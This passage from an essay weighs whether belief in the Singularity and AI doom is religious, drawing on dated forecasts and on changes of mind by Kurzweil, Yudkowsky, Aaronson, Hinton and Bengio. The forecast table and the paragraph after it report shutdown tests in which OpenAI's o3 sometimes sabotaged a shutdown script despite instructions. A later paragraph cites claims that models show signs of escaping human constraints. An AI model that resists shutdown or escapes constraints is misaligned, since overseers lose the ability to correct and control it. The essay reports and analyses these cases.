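*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) made the third charge. Fideists hold that people ought to believe some important things without evidence, or even against it. The paper accepts only two respectable grounds for believing in something momentous and unseen, a deductive argument or direct perception, and finds neither for the Singularity. This leaves out weighing incomplete evidence, which is how people support most forecasts. A doctor, for example, may use such evidence to forecast an epidemic next winter without being able to prove or observe it.

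The paper did mention an observation that counted against the Singularity, that a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to converse. That was true in 2011, but machines have since caught up. This ought to count as evidence for the Singularity if the toddler's lead was evidence against it.

Dated forecasts are a better test, and both sides have some to regret.

| Made | Forecast or argument | What happened |
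|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kurzweil: by 2009 people will create most text by dictating to computers | They went on typing |
| About 2001 | Singularity Institute: AI will pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | Omohundro: machines with almost any goal will have reason to resist being switched off | In tests in 2025, some models sabotaged a shutdown script |
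| 2011 | Bringsjord and Bringsjord: machines are hopeless at conversation compared with a toddler | Chatbots now converse far better than toddlers |
| 2021 | An AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky: at least 16 per cent. Christiano: about 8 per cent | Two companies' systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |

Both men thought the Olympiad result unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so it is real but modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The shutdown tests are harder to interpret. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script even when told to allow the shutdown. But the model may only have learned in training to put finishing its tasks above everything else, which is worrying for a different reason.

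In a 2024 book, Kurzweil repeated his best-known predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. The 2029 date looked eccentric in 1999 but no longer does. Even so, Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty*, in which a transhumanist criticises his own movement, compares Kurzweil's confidence with that of people who announce the end of the world. This criticism is about how sure he is, so it could hold even if his predictions come true.

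Yudkowsky has changed his mind on major questions. He stopped expecting superintelligence to be benevolent by default, and in 2023 he admitted that GPT-4 was more intelligent than he had expected that kind of technology to become. Sceptics have changed their views too. Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that people have a duty to give reasons "open to refutation and revision". In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

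It is much harder to say what would make Yudkowsky less worried. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people. He thought MIRI's early writings had treated this ability as very hard to build, so its arrival should count as good news. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and doubted only that it would care about them. Earlier MIRI writing supports that reply. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that the good behaviour of weaker machines is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave, which leaves very little that could reassure them in advance. If machines far more capable than people stayed under control for years, that would refute them, but nobody can safely run that test first.

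Ordinary members may be less responsive to evidence than their leaders. One commenter on Briggs's post had asked many effective altruists why they thought AI was so dangerous, and the first answer was often that a lot of smart people were worried. Someone who believes for that reason will change their mind only when those people change theirs.

Religious people can change their beliefs in response to evidence. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011 and the end of the world for 21 October. When nothing visible happened in May, he said that God's judgment had been spiritual and moved the Rapture to October. In 2012 he admitted that he had been wrong to set any date. The standard example of unshakeable belief is a small American group that expected a flood and a flying saucer in December 1954. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of the group, reported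 that members responded to the failure by looking for converts. But in 2025 Thomas Kelly, drawing on newly opened archives, reported that the leader recanted and the group soon broke up.

### Agreement from outside

People with other backgrounds share these fears, which suggests that the fears don't come only from the rationalists' reading and upbringing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, according to Ball, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might be only a few years or decades away. In October 2026 he published an appeal to safety-minded staff, "If you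 prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

Neither Hinton nor Bengio came to AI through LessWrong, and both had reason to be proud of the technology they were warning about. But they are not a random sample of experts. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has called the idea that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Hinton and Bengio had also had years to hear the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their agreement shows that these arguments can persuade experts, but it is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

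In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They know the systems firsthand, but they are the least independent of these witnesses, because effective altruists and rationalists have gone to work at such companies for years. Ball argues that the industry itself imposed the story of a world-destroying AI. Companies don't usually promote a product by asking to slow its development, though a slower pace could benefit those already ahead.

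The most culturally distant source to agree was *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the officially atheist Chinese Communist Party. Its November 2026 essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Californian transhumanist culture cannot easily explain why a party journal would print this. But "intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's phrase, so the idea had evidently reached China from abroad, and a government that wants more control over AI has its own reasons to publish such warnings.

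All of these people and documents express concern about losing control of AI, but none suggests that it would be all-knowing. A model could escape its constraints without knowing what its developers would do next. Their agreement supports the view that AI could become dangerous while still ignorant in ordinary ways, but it doesn't support the claim about the falling apple.

### Calling it religion instead of answering it

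Defenders often complain that critics call these beliefs religious to avoid answering the arguments for them. Briggs declined to discuss the arguments and said he only wanted to point out their form. Ball writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He gives good reasons to distrust the way the industry presents itself, but they don't establish how likely disaster is, because a company can profit from a frightening story whether the chance is 10 per cent or one in a million.

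Some headlines make it easier to avoid the question of whether the danger is real. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) asks whether the threat is "just a modern religious myth", but a real danger can also attract myths. Drachman (2026), in *Is AI Becoming the World's New Religion?*, asks the religious scholar Johan Eddebo how terrified people should be. A scholar of religion is a good person to ask about an obsession with AI, but not about whether the machines are dangerous.

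Other critics make the comparison but also examine the belief itself. Horgan named Yudkowsky and a scientist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people whose beliefs he finds preposterous. He then questioned Yudkowsky at length, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knows whether self-improvement would speed up or stall. Aaronson joked about the "Rapture of the Nerds" in 2008, but conceded that it broke no known law of physics and gave his reasons for thinking it a long way off. The complaint therefore applies only to some critics.

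Nobody has time to examine every prophecy, and it is reasonable to skip those that resemble past failures. One of Briggs's commenters pointed out that most people have heard many convincing arguments for things that turned out to be false, so they are often wise to ignore one more. In a post about a debate over religion itself on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked only that people who dismiss a subject because of what it reminds them of say so, and not claim to have engaged with it. A busy private citizen has a better excuse for skipping the argument than a minister responsible for AI policy, who can pay people to check it.
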